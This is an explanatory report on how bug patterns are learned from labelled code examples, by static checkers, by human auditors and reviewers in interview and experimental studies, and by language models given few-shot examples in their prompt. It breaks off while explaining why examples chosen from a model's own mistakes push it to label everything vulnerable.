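# Learning bug patterns from labelled examples: human code auditors, AI auditors and AI-written code

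## How static analysis works and what a labelled example can teach

A bug pattern is a recurring way in which code goes wrong. For example, a program may check that a number is not negative and then divide by it, but zero passes the check and makes the division fail. Code auditors, who search existing code for bugs, meet the same patterns in unrelated projects. One way to learn these patterns is from labelled examples, which are pieces of code that somebody has marked as containing the pattern (buggy) or free of it (non-buggy). In *BUGSCOPE*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe human auditors as learning patterns from old bug reports, and their system tries to teach a language model in a similar way.

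How much a few examples can teach depends partly on what anyone can find out by reading code. Computer scientists were studying this question long before language models existed.

### Checkers

Static analysis means examining a program without running it. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) traces its use in compilers to the early 1960s, when it served to make programs faster. Its use for finding bugs came later. Testing, by contrast, runs the program on chosen inputs and can reveal failures only on those inputs. The textbook includes a short C program full of pointer errors that misbehaves only when started with exactly 42 arguments. A tester would be unlikely to try that number, and a standard compiler's warnings miss the errors too. An analysis that tracked which pointers may be null could catch many of them.

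A checker is a program that scans code for one bug pattern by fixed rules, which a person traditionally writes. CodeQL, a tool from GitHub, turns source code into a database, and an analyst writes the rules as queries against it. For a Java program, according to GitHub's *About CodeQL*, one table has a row for every expression and another has a row for every statement. GitHub recommends the tool for variant analysis, in which an engineer starts from one known vulnerability and reworks a query until it also finds the same flaw in other forms. Here a person learns the bug pattern from an example. First drafts of a query tend to produce false reports. GitHub's *Refining a query to account for edge cases* starts with a C++ query that looks for private fields a constructor doesn't initialise, then adds conditions to remove the false reports.

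Infer, a checker that Facebook runs on its own code, uses heavier analysis. It summarizes what each procedure needs and what it may return, then applies that summary wherever other code calls the procedure. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), by the company's engineers, credits these summaries with letting the analysis cover millions of lines of code.

Writing such tools takes specialists and time. In *Neural Bug Finding*, Habib and Pradel (2019) examined 20 of the checkers in Error Prone, Google's tool for Java, which averaged 170 lines of code each, on top of about 156,000 lines of shared infrastructure and tests. Even so, leading tools missed more than 95% of almost 600 real bugs in an earlier study by the same researchers, mainly because each bug pattern needs its own checker and nobody has written most of them.

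### Why no analyser is exact

More checkers would help, but no checker for a pattern like division by zero can be right about every program. This follows from Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which shows that no procedure can correctly answer a non-trivial question about program behaviour for every program in an ordinary programming language.

No detector of division by zero can be exact. If one were, we could take any computation that never divides and write a program that carries it out and then divides 1 by 0. This program fails if and only if the computation finishes, so we could use the detector to find out whether any such computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no program can determine that for every computation. Møller and Schwartzbach use the same construction with a variable that keeps the value 17 unless a simulated machine halts. They also prove the stronger result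 that no analyser can always decide whether a program may fail, even if every program it analyses is sure to finish.

The difficulty also arises outside contrived programs that simulate machines. One of the textbook's examples reads three whole numbers and prints whether their cubes add up to 42. If it were changed to divide by the difference between that sum and 42, deciding whether it can crash would mean deciding whether three cubes can add up to 42. That number theory problem was open from 1954 until 2019, when it was solved with more than a million hours of computing.

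An analyser can still be useful for most real programs if it is allowed to return "maybe" sometimes. If the tool reports these uncertain cases, developers get false alarms (false positives). If it leaves them out, some real bugs go unreported (false negatives). The meaning of "sound" depends on which kind of mistake matters more. A sound verification tool never misses an error of the kind it checks for, whereas a sound testing tool reports only real errors.

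Some tools leave the decision to the user. The division-by-zero check in JetBrains' programming environment can be set to report divisors that may be zero on only some paths through the code, and JetBrains' *Division by zero* warns that this option can occasionally produce false positives. Facebook's engineers accepted more false alarms where a missed bug could compromise security or privacy, and fewer where the issue was a matter of style. They also admit that missed bugs and false alarms are both hard to count. Nobody knows how many bugs a tool has missed, and judging every report true or false in a large, constantly changing codebase would take people far too long.

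### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers measure the two kinds of error with precision, the share of reported bugs that are real, and recall, the share of known bugs that the tool reports. Suppose a project contains 10 known bugs of one pattern, and a checker reports 8 places, 6 of which are real bugs. The checker's precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, which matters when the two are far apart. If the project has 1,000 divisions and a checker flags them all, it has 100% recall and 1% precision. The ordinary average of those is 50.5%, while the F1 is about 2%.

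Precision also depends on how rare the bug is in the code being checked. On a test set of 100 buggy functions and 100 clean ones, a detector that flags 90% of buggy functions and 10% of clean ones makes 90 correct reports and 10 false ones, so its precision is 90%. On a codebase with 100 buggy functions and 10,000 clean ones, the same detector makes 90 correct reports and 1,000 false ones, and its precision drops to about 8%.

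### One buggy function and its fix

Here is a small C function that divides a total among `u` people and returns -1 as an error code.

```c
int share(int total, int u) {
    if (u < 0) return -1;
    return total / u;
}
```

The guard stops negative values of `u` and lets zero through. Guo and colleagues call this pattern an insufficient zero check. The fix changes one line, to `if (u <= 0) return -1;`. The two versions together form a before-and-after pair, one buggy and one non-buggy example. (That `u` is a whole number matters. With floating-point numbers, *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* shows, a program can test that a value is not zero and later find that it is zero, with no visible change in between.)

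A learner who has seen only the buggy version, with its label, can't tell what makes it buggy. At least five rules would flag that one example: the problem might be any division, any division with a guard in front of it, the name `u`, the characters `< 0`, or a guard that lets zero through.

Five more labelled examples can test the candidate rules. A rule is rejected if it flags clean code or passes buggy code. Four of the examples are clean: an unrelated function with no division; a function that computes `total / 12`; the fixed version of `share`; and a version that keeps the original guard and adds a second one below it, `if (u == 0) return 0;`. The fifth is buggy and divides inside the check instead of after it: `if (n >= 0) return total / n;`.

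| Rule: flag any division... | No division (clean) | `total / 12` (clean) | The fix (clean) | Second guard added (clean) | `n >= 0` version (buggy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at all | stands | falls | falls | falls | stands |
| with a guard | stands | stands | falls | falls | stands |
| by a variable named `u` | stands | stands | falls | falls | falls |
| with `< 0` in its guard | stands | stands | stands | falls | falls |
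| whose guards let zero through | stands | stands | stands | stands | stands |

The unrelated function eliminates no rules, because none of them flag it. The fixed function eliminates three. Every remaining rule was kept because it flags the buggy function, and a clean example can contradict a rule only if the rule flags that example too. So the more a clean example has in common with the buggy one, the more rules it can eliminate. This is the reason to use near-identical negative examples, and it applies to any learner that tries to fit the labels.

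However, a learner who has seen only the buggy function and its fix could still believe that the characters `< 0` are the problem. The version with the second guard refutes that, because it contains every line of the buggy function and is still safe. Its first guard alone would let zero through, so the rule has to be about whether all the guards together let zero through.

Clean examples can expose a rule that is too broad, because it flags good code, but not one that is too narrow. For example, no clean example contradicts a rule that flags only exact copies of `share`, yet that rule will never find another bug. Only a second buggy example, such as the `n >= 0` version, shows that the rule misses something. A learner therefore needs varied buggy examples to reveal rules that are too narrow, as well as clean examples that closely resemble the buggy ones to reveal rules that are too broad.

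Real fixes usually include changes unrelated to the bug. If the programmer who repaired `share` had also renamed `u` to `members`, the pair would not have ruled out the rule about the name.

### When the function is not enough

Everything so far assumes that the labels are correct, and with four lines of code to go on they may not be. Suppose the only code that calls `share` looks like this:

```c
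if (members > 0) result = share(total, members);
```

Zero now never reaches the division, so the function marked "buggy" cannot fail in this program, though a cautious programmer might repair it anyway. A version of `share` with no guard at all looks worse than the original but is also safe here. The label applies to the function together with the code around it, so a learner who sees only the function may draw the wrong lesson from a correct label.

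Such cases are common. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, Infer found a line that used a pointer without checking whether it was null. The null value comes from a chain of calls several procedures deep, so the bug isn't visible from the code near that line. Infer's trace of the error has 61 steps. In 2017, Facebook's engineers reviewed past bug fixes and found that for null pointers, data races and security issues, more than half of the fixes concerned bugs that spanned several procedures.

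Missing context also causes false alarms. *False positives*, a guide for users of the analysis tool CodeChecker, describes loops that always run at least once, though the analyser cannot prove it. The analyser then explores a path on which the loop never runs, and may report a bug on a path that no real execution takes.

An audit for one bug pattern usually begins at a seed, a place where the pattern could occur, such as a division or a memory allocation. The next step is context retrieval, in which the auditor collects the other code needed to decide whether the bug is present, such as the function's callers and any checks they make before calling it. The auditor searches backwards from a division to find where the divisor came from, and forwards from an allocation to see whether every path releases the memory.

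### From thousands of examples to a handful

The idea of having a machine learn such rules from labelled code is not new, but for a long time the labels were hard to obtain. In *Pattern-Based Vulnerability Discovery*, Yamaguchi (2015) found the idea intriguing but turned mostly to methods that look for structure in code without labels. He argued that good examples of vulnerable code take a lot of labour to produce, and that many vulnerabilities are so specific to one program that an outside analyst with limited time could not assemble a useful set.

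Habib and Pradel got around the problem by using a checker to label the code. They ran Error Prone over 112 open-source Java projects, treating the methods it flagged as buggy and the rest as non-buggy. For each of 20 bug patterns, they trained a separate neural network whose input was only the first 50 tokens (words and symbols) of a method. The number of buggy examples ranged from 45 for the rarest pattern to 268,304 for the most common. They acknowledge that a network trained this way is unlikely to outperform the checker it imitates. They wanted to find out whether learning from examples works at all when examples are plentiful.

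On test sets with equal numbers of buggy and clean methods, it had a median precision of 91% and a median recall of 94%, but these figures made it look much better than it was. One pattern concerns Java classes that redefine the method `equals` without also redefining `hashCode`. The network for this pattern scored 98% precision, but when the researchers inspected it, they found it had learned to flag every method that begins by declaring `equals`. Clean methods chosen at random hardly ever begin that way, so the rule was almost never wrong in training or testing. With clean and buggy methods in realistic proportions, precision fell to 8%. The any-division rule from the table fits its examples for the same reason when every clean example is the unrelated function.

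Other networks learned similar rules. The one for missing `@Override` annotations had largely memorised the names of methods that programmers often override, such as `toString` and `run`. Another looked for bugs in code that checks whether an object exists, takes a lock and checks again. This pattern is safe only if the code declares the object's field in a particular way, outside the method. Correct versions almost never appeared in the data, so the network learned to flag every use of the pattern and was right 96% of the time.

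Habib and Pradel also tried replacing the random clean code in their training data with near-identical negatives, choosing for each buggy method a clean one with a similar mix of tokens. When they tested with a realistic ratio of buggy to clean code, median precision rose only from 0.46% to 0.59%, or from about one real bug in 217 reports to one in 170, and median recall fell from 93% to 81%. Training on all the available clean code raised median precision much further, to 71%, but lowered recall to 31%.

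That result is poor support for the argument from the table, though the experiment probably tests a weaker idea. Two methods can share most of their vocabulary and differ in a dozen ways, whereas a before-and-after pair may differ in one character. For about half of the patterns, the deciding fact also lay outside the method, so it was not in the network's input and no choice of examples could have helped. And the full set of clean code includes the near-identical methods, so its success does not show that closeness is unimportant. Still, the experiment suggests that knowing which rules the examples permit does not guarantee that a given learner will find the right one.

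With a large language model, a user can put a few labelled examples into the prompt, the text that the model receives as input, and ask the model to use them to judge new code. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model uses the examples without any change to its weights, the numbers set by training. Because this takes two or three examples per pattern instead of thousands, Yamaguchi's objection about labour mostly no longer applies. A person can choose the examples by hand and add the fix, an explanation and the code of the callers. Some systems, such as KNighter, have the model write a checker instead of judging the code itself.

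A language model also starts with some knowledge of division by zero, so it is presumably unlikely to settle on a rule about the letter `u`. But it can go wrong in other ways. When Guo and colleagues had a model derive its instructions for detecting insufficient zero checks directly from bug reports, the instructions were reduced to checking whether the code validates the divisor before dividing. That rule misses the bug in `share`, because the buggy version does validate `u`, but inadequately. It also flags safe divisions when the check is in a caller.

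The logic of examples shows what a learner could conclude from them, but not what any actual learner does. Interviews and experiments with people could show whether human auditors pick up patterns by comparing buggy code with similar clean code. To find out whether such comparisons help a model find bugs, researchers need controlled tests with and without them in the prompt. A learned pattern may also fail to transfer to code unlike the examples, such as code from another project or another kind of author. Habib and Pradel's examples all came from human programmers. A model that writes code may seldom forget a zero check but make different mistakes, and an auditor trained on human mistakes would be likely to miss them.

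## How human auditors learn bug patterns: interviews and experiments

BugScope is based on the claim that human auditors learn patterns from old bug reports and recognise them in unfamiliar code. Guo and colleagues cite no study of auditors to support this claim. Other researchers have interviewed auditors, watched them work, and run experiments on reviewers, who examine proposed changes to a program.

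At least three things could explain why one person spots the bug in `share`, the function whose guard lets zero through, while a colleague misses it. She may recognise the mistake from other guards that let zero through, which is a learned pattern. She may know no more than her colleague but be checking every division because somebody asked her to, which is directed attention. Or she may know that a group in this program can lose its last member, so that zero does reach the division. This is system knowledge, which covers the program and the platform it runs on.

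BugScope imitates how human auditors learn bug patterns from examples. If auditors succeed mostly through attention or knowledge of the system, BugScope may be imitating the less important part of what they do.

### What auditors say about their experience

For *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, Votipka (2020) interviewed 10 software testers and 15 white-hat hackers in 2017, for 40 to 75 minutes each. The testers mostly checked their own companies' products for all kinds of malfunctions, while the hackers looked for security flaws to report. Because experts do parts of their job without noticing, the interviewer asked each person to break their work down into goals, steps and the cues that trigger each step.

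The two groups described much the same process. They first gather information about a program, including its past bugs. Then they work out what the program does, identify its attack surface (the parts that an outsider can influence) and explore how it handles unusual inputs. They repeat these last three steps until they recognise a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and then they report it.

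Four hackers sometimes worked in the opposite direction. They searched the code for calls known to be risky, such as C's `memcpy`, which copies data without checking that it fits. They then traced backwards from each call to see whether outside input could reach it. In this report's terms, they started from a seed and retrieved its context.

The hackers had seen a wider range of vulnerabilities than the testers. All 15 hackers read vulnerability reports about a variety of programs, but only one tester did. Thirteen hackers and four testers had taken part in hacking exercises, though the testers' exercises were workplace competitions with a narrow focus. The two groups described similar levels of knowledge about operating systems, programming languages and network protocols. Votipka concluded that experience in finding vulnerabilities was the most important difference between them.

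Much of what the participants said about experience fits BugScope's premise. Fourteen hackers and six testers mentioned learning to recognise patterns that indicate a problem. Twenty of the 25 keep a list, on paper or in their heads, of the vulnerabilities they have seen, and go through it with each new piece of software. One hacker said that a loop running over his input makes him think of reading or writing past the end of an array. A tester who happened to find a flaw in her product's LinkedIn login then tested the Facebook and Twitter logins for the same flaw. Another hacker spent a summer on a complex program and found nothing. He then read bug reports about similar programs, went back, and found a vulnerability after about a month.

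That hacker also described the closest thing in the interviews to learning from a pair of buggy and fixed code. Before he reads a report, he opens the vulnerable version of the program and checks whether he can see the bug. If he can't, he reads what the issue was, where in the code it was and how the developers fixed it. But this is one man's habit, and Votipka describes participants more generally as reading reports to learn about new types of vulnerability and new ways of finding them, which need not involve any correct code.

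Old bug reports can also show auditors where to look without teaching them a pattern. Twelve participants said they search the parts of a program where people have already found several bugs, because, as one tester put it, "bugs cluster". Someone could use reports this way without understanding any of the earlier bugs.

All the hackers and eight of the testers also stressed system knowledge. Eight participants said it helps them notice when a developer has misunderstood how the underlying system behaves. One hacker said he hadn't understood where attacks could enter until he wrote an operating system kernel for a course. Afterwards he thought of the channel through which a virtual machine communicates with the graphics processor. An auditor can find a flaw like that by reasoning about the system, without having seen an earlier case.

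Interviews cannot show which of these things causes success. Votipka did not measure how well anyone found bugs. On average, the hackers rated their own skill at 3.5 out of 5 and the testers rated theirs at 2.5, yet three testers and only two hackers reported finding more than 500 vulnerabilities. The hackers were also younger, worked as outsiders and often searched for vulnerabilities as a hobby. A talented and persistent person may read more reports and also find more bugs, even if the reading didn't help. The hacker who succeeded after his failed summer had read the reports, but he had also worked for another month.

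People's accounts of their own habits also depend on how they are asked. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 developers and surveyed another 182 for *Software Security during Modern Code Review*. When asked which issues they look for in a review, only nine survey respondents mentioned security. After the survey brought up security, 111 said they always consider it. Votipka told recruits that the study was about finding vulnerabilities, then asked them how they had developed their skills. People asked in this way are more likely to credit experience, but that doesn't explain why the hackers described so much more variety than the testers.

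### Watching reverse engineers

An observer can catch some of what people forget to mention. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) watched 16 reverse engineers with at least three years' experience. Reverse engineers work out what a program does, usually without its source code. Each participant chose a program they had recently analysed and repeated the analysis while the interviewer asked about each decision. Nearly all of them shared their screens.

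They worked in three phases. In the first, an overview, they listed the program's text strings and its calls to outside functions, and some ran it to see what it did. They then scanned the parts that looked promising, without reading every line. Once they had a specific question from the scan, they did focused experiments, running the code under chosen conditions or, if that was impractical, reading a short stretch closely. They then went back to scanning with what they had learned.

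During the scan they relied on what the researchers call beacons, recognisable details that let an expert guess what a piece of code is for. One malware analyst saw the names of several well-known websites, then calls that opened network connections, then a check on the result. He concluded that the program was testing for internet access, because that was where he usually saw that sequence. Fifteen of the 16 formed hypotheses about the code's purpose or possible flaws by comparing it with earlier cases. If nothing looked familiar, they turned to slower methods, such as studying how the program behaved when it ran. The researchers connect this use of past cases with the psychologist Gary Klein's theory that experts judge a situation quickly by recognising its similarity to past ones. Klein and others have found that firefighters and military officers make decisions in the same way.

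Recognition only began the analysis, however. One participant was checking whether a program could be made to read memory that nothing had written to. The relevant code had roughly this shape:

```c
int x;                             /* nothing written yet */
if (id_alloc(&x) == -1) exit(1);
use(x);                            /* reads x */
```

If any route through `id_alloc` failed to write `x`, the last line might read whatever happened to be in memory. He went through the four routes and found that two didn't write `x`, which looked like a bug. He then checked their return values and found that both returned -1, which makes the program exit before it reads `x`. An auditor who had learned only that reading unwritten memory is dangerous would have reported a false positive.

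Fourteen of the 16 also used their experience to choose what to examine, and one kept a prioritised list of the iPhone functions that app developers tend to misuse. This complicates the division into three explanations, because auditors use learned patterns partly to decide where to look.

The demonstrations are better evidence than recollection because the interviewer could see the steps. But the participants were repeating work whose outcome they already knew, on programs they had picked themselves. The study also included no novices, so it can't show that experience made the difference. It shows that experts work by recognition, but not how they learned what they recognise or whether a few examples would be enough to teach it.

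### The same mistake in a familiar and an unfamiliar form

Experiments can show causes more directly, because the researcher decides what each participant sees. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. Each participant received one of two versions at random. Both contained the same basic mistake of using a value from outside the program without checking it.

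In one version, the program pasted an employee's ID directly into a database query, so an attacker could type part of a query instead of an ID and the database would run it. This flaw is called SQL injection, and it appears in textbooks and cartoons. In the other version, the program accepted a quantity without checking its limits, so a user could gain by entering a negative number. That flaw is similar to the one in `share`, where the program also fails to exclude a harmful value.

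Of the 80 reviewers who received code with the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it. Of the 66 who received code with the unchecked quantity, 14 (21%) did. The odds of finding a flaw are the number of reviewers who found it divided by the number who missed it, which is 52/28 for the SQL injection and 14/52 for the unchecked quantity. The paper reports an odds ratio of 6.9, the first figure divided by the second. This is easy to misread as the ratio of the probabilities, which is only about 3.

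These figures suggest that developers rely more on learned patterns than on a general grasp of the principle. The versions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have been about equally able. If 65% of such developers find the SQL injection and only 21% find the unchecked quantity, then at least 44% would find the first and miss the second. That figure is subject to sampling error, but it suggests that many people who can recognise unchecked input in a well-known form do not apply the idea to a less well-known one. When asked how they had spotted the SQL injection, people most often said that it is common and easy to notice. The next most common answer was that they had seen it before.

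However, the experiment did not control what reviewers had learned beforehand, and the two flaws differ in more than how well known they are. Reviewers of one version could see the dangerous query on the screen, while reviewers of the other had to imagine someone entering a negative number and work out who would benefit. That extra step may explain part of the gap.

The researchers then told the participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming its type, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 80 who had missed their flaw, 20 found it on the second look (13 of 28 for the SQL injection and 7 of 52 for the unchecked quantity). Several said they had been looking for other kinds of problem the first time. No comparison group took a second look without a warning, so some of the 20 might have found the flaw anyway. However, the change also contained a bug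 unrelated to security, which 70 people had missed the first time and nobody found on the second look. A second reading alone may therefore not have helped much, though people looking for a vulnerability could also overlook an ordinary bug.

The warning therefore seems to have helped people who already knew the pattern but were focused on something else. It helped much less with the unfamiliar flaw, which 45 people missed twice.

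### A request and a checklist

A later experiment included the comparison group that the test of the warning lacked. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 participants a 160-line code change that let users register for a web service. The change had two security flaws. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

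The researchers divided the participants at random into four groups. The first only reviewed the change. The second also received a definition of a software vulnerability and a request to look for security issues. The other two received the same request and a checklist. One checklist had 22 items, two of them about the planted flaws, and the other had seven, all relevant to the change.

| Group | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
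|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Request | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Request and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Request and 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper reports that the three groups with the request were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this too is an odds ratio. If we count each reviewer's two chances separately, the first group found 12% of the flaws it was shown and the other three found 54%.

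This is the strongest evidence for directed attention in any of these studies. The request did not mention passwords, logs or MD5, so it can hardly have taught anyone either pattern. Many reviewers already knew enough to find the flaws but were not using that knowledge. This is consistent with ordinary code review. In their paper on the 2021 experiment, Braz and colleagues cite an analysis of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, in which only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

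Even so, more than half of the people who received the request missed the logged password, and more than a third missed MD5. In the group that received only the request, those who missed MD5 mostly blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. Directing someone's attention to a line does not help if they believe the line is fine. For example, one participant with a checklist considered the choice of MD5 during the review and judged it a good one.

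The checklists, which put the relevant issue into words, are the closest thing here to teaching a pattern by description. They made no significant difference beyond the request. A few participants said they ignored the checklist or read it only after their review, so this partly tests whether people use checklists at all. The groups were also too small to rule out a modest benefit. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about how much a general description of a bug pattern can help someone who doesn't know what the pattern looks like in code. No group received examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether examples would have helped more.

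Both experiments by Braz and her colleagues also measured only whether people found the planted flaws, which corresponds to recall. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious may report more real bugs and more false ones. Braz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment for its conclusion that finding a vulnerability takes several reviewers. In that experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and the developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of the variation between reviewers may therefore have come from how readily they reported something as a vulnerability.

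The more experienced of those 30 developers were not necessarily more accurate. In the two later experiments, years of professional experience did not significantly predict detection once the researchers controlled for other factors. This is compatible with Votipka's interviews, because ten years on one product may expose a developer to fewer kinds of vulnerability than two years of hacking exercises. However, the statistical models had many variables and few participants, so they could easily have missed a real effect of experience.

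### One marked bug as an example

A comment on a particular line is closer to a labelled example than a broad request to look for security issues is, because the comment marks a piece of code as buggy and explains why. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether such a comment helps a reviewer find another bug of the same type, and whether it makes the reviewer more likely to overlook bugs of other types.

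Each of the 85 developers reviewed one of two Java changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half the reviewers, chosen at random, saw a comment, apparently from a colleague, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type. The researchers counted how many reviewers found the other two bugs.

In the first change, the matching bugs were two parameters that might be null, so the method would crash if it received no object where it expected one. Of the 21 reviewers who saw the comment, 13 (62%) found the second null bug, compared with 2 of the 17 (12%) who didn't see it. In the second change, the comment was about a corner case, an unusual input for which the program returned the wrong answer. This comment had no clear effect. The other corner-case bug was found by 10 of the 22 reviewers who saw the comment and 8 of the 25 who didn't.

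Spadini and colleagues attribute the difference to what reviewers normally look for. Developers check corner cases anyway, so a comment about one adds little. They rarely check parameters for null, because they expect the calling code to have done so. The comment about null reminded them of something they knew but usually ignored.

The jump from 12% to 62% is the best evidence in this literature that one example can help a person find another bug like it, but all three explanations fit it. The comment may have shown some reviewers what a null-parameter bug looks like. Some of those who saw no comment said they had missed the bug because they had not considered that Java's `Integer` type can be null. The comment may instead have directed reviewers' attention, as the researchers believe. Reviewers may also have learned something about this program from it. If a colleague flags a missing null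 check as a bug, a reader may infer that the callers here do not screen out null, whereas the usual reason for not checking is the assumption that they do.

The corner-case result may also have another explanation. Two null bugs in the same change look much alike, but "corner case" covers almost any input that the programmer forgot, so one such bug may reveal little about the next. If so, an example's usefulness depends on how specific its pattern is. This is a guess, because the experiment did not vary specificity.

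The researchers found no significant effect of the comment on whether reviewers found other bugs. In the first change, 14 of 21 reviewers with the comment found the corner-case bug (67%), compared with 14 of 17 without it (82%). In the second, 13 of 22 with the comment found the null bug (59%), compared with 16 of 25 without it (64%). Reviewers with the comment did worse in both cases, and the first difference is not small. The paper's range of plausible odds ratios for that difference runs from 0.09 to 2.00, so the comment could have greatly reduced the odds of finding the bug or doubled them. The experiment is not good evidence that an example makes reviewers miss other bugs, but it was too small to rule that out.

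The second null bug was also in the same change as the first, written in the same style and visible on the screen at the same time. This design therefore does not test BugScope's premise, which is about a person applying a pattern to a different program, perhaps months later.

### What a teaching experiment would need

None of these experiments taught people a bug pattern from buggy and correct code and then tested them on new code. Two other projects came closer to teaching. In one, described in *Unintentional Security Flaws in Code* (2024), junior developers repaired five vulnerable pieces of code. Some used an analysis tool that pointed out the root cause of each vulnerability, and others used a baseline tool. They then repeated ten programming exercises they had tried before, without a tool either time. From the results, the researchers suggest that the root-cause tool may teach secure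 coding better. But the exercises involved writing code rather than searching it for bugs, and they were not new to the developers.

*On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (2022) describes a planned experiment in which participants train in finding vulnerabilities before choosing between proposed repairs. All participants were to complete the training, so the design provides no way to measure its effect.

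A direct test of BugScope's premise would need to randomly assign people to at least three groups. The first would study several buggy examples of a pattern. The second would study the same examples alongside near-identical correct code, such as the fixed version of `share` and the version with a second guard. The third would see no examples but, like the others, would be asked to look for that kind of bug, so that directed attention alone could not explain a difference. Everyone would then search an unfamiliar program, which would keep system knowledge roughly equal. The program would have to contain both real bugs and correct code that resembles the pattern, because otherwise a person who had learned to flag every division would get a perfect score.

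Such an experiment is awkward to run on people. They can't forget an example and retake the test without it, so each condition needs its own group, and the groups have to be large because developers vary so much. But when a language model learns only from its prompt, researchers can give it the same function with and without examples and compare the answers.

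## Putting labelled examples in a model's prompt: controlled tests

In the simplest of these tests, researchers show a model several functions labelled vulnerable or not vulnerable, then ask whether a new function is vulnerable. This is called few-shot prompting, and asking the same question without examples is called zero-shot prompting. Most of these tests concern security vulnerabilities rather than bugs in general, because public records of security fixes provide ready-made labels.

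In *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Hannan, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of examples in the prompt matters. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Gemma-3-4B, two small models that anyone can download, and GPT-5-mini, a cheaper relative of OpenAI's GPT-5. They told each model to answer only yes or no.

### Two ways to choose examples

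The first method, Learn-from-Mistakes, chooses examples that the model gets wrong, in the hope that they will correct its weaknesses. It starts with no examples in the prompt and asks the model whether each function in a labelled training set is vulnerable, one at a time. Whenever the model is wrong, the method adds the function and its correct label to the prompt, where they stay for all later functions. After one pass, it picks 20 of the mistakes at random and uses the same 20 for every test function.

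The second method, Learn-from-Nearest-Neighbors, chooses functions that resemble the one in question. A separate model turns the test function and each training function into vectors, which are lists of numbers, so that similar pieces of code get similar vectors. The method then measures the cosine of the angle between the test function's vector and each training function's vector, and puts the 20 training functions with the highest values in the prompt. For `share`, these might be other functions that divide a total by a count. A buggy function and its fixed version are nearly identical, so if the training set has both, this method will often pick both, which provides the kind of contrast that eliminated most of the wrong rules about `share`.

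The test functions came from four datasets. PrimeVul and DiverseVul contain C and C++ functions from open-source projects, SVEN has one part in C and C++ and another in Python, and NodeMedic contains JavaScript packages in which outside data may reach a dangerous call. The table shows the percentage of functions that each model labelled correctly.

| Test set | Model | No examples | Random examples | Mistakes | Similar functions |
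|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul (C/C++) | Gemma | 59.9 | 52.2 | 51.6 | 52.7 |
| | Qwen | 50.0 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 48.3 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 53.5 | 56.0 | 55.0 | 55.5 |
| DiverseVul (C/C++) | Gemma | 61.9 | 54.5 | 52.5 | 51.2 |
| | Qwen | 49.7 | 59.9 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 59.3 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 59.0 |
| SVEN (C/C++) | Gemma | 47.8 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 47.1 |
| | Qwen | 50.0 | 49.1 | 50.0 | 50.4 |
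| | GPT-5-mini | 53.3 | 60.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 |
| SVEN (Python) | Gemma | 58.7 | 55.8 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| | Qwen | 70.5 | 61.6 | 50.0 | 79.2 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 76.3 | 78.9 | 77.6 | 89.5 |
| NodeMedic (JavaScript) | Gemma | 50.6 | 68.7 | 72.5 | 75.8 |
| | Qwen | 37.5 | 63.2 | 72.0 | 71.3 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 75.7 | 79.4 | 76.7 | 78.8 |

The clearest gain is in Python. Similar examples helped all three models, and they raised GPT-5-mini's score from 58 of the 76 functions to 68. The model found 32 of the 38 vulnerable functions either way, but its false alarms fell from 12 to 2. Good negative examples should have this effect, but the difference is only ten functions in a single run.

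The JavaScript gains are less impressive when compared with always answering "yes". About 72.5% of the NodeMedic test cases are vulnerable, so that strategy gets 72.5% right and has an F1 of 0.84. With examples chosen from its mistakes, Gemma answered "yes" every time. Qwen got at most 75.1% right with any method. These two small models may have learned from the examples mostly that "yes" is usually the right answer. GPT-5-mini did slightly better with random examples than with similar ones.

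In C and C++, examples mostly made little difference or worsened results. The exception is Qwen on DiverseVul, where its score rose from 49.7% to 65.9% when the examples were similar functions. DiverseVul has no before-and-after pairs, so its vulnerable and safe functions may differ in many ways unrelated to the bug, and similar examples could help a model exploit those differences. On PrimeVul, which does have pairs, the same method left Qwen slightly below chance.

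Hannan and colleagues suggest that the models may know Python better. The evidence of a bug may also be easier to see in Python. An SQL injection often shows up within one function, whereas whether a C function writes past the end of an array may depend on a size that other code has set. The number of bug types doesn't explain the gap by itself, because similar examples barely helped on the C part of SVEN, which has only seven types.

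### Why mistakes push a model towards "vulnerable"

With examples chosen from its own mistakes, Qwen flagged at least 99% of the vulnerable functions in all five test sets. In the four balanced sets, it also flagged every safe function. On the C part of SVEN, for instance, it went from labelling every function safe to labelling every function vulnerable. Its accuracy stayed at 50%, but its F1 rose from 0 to 0.67, which could be mistaken for a large improvement.

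A likely cause is the mix of labels. A model that labels every function safe is wrong only about the vulnerable ones, so the first examples it collects are all labelled "vulnerable". It can then fit them by repeating that label, without learning anything about code.

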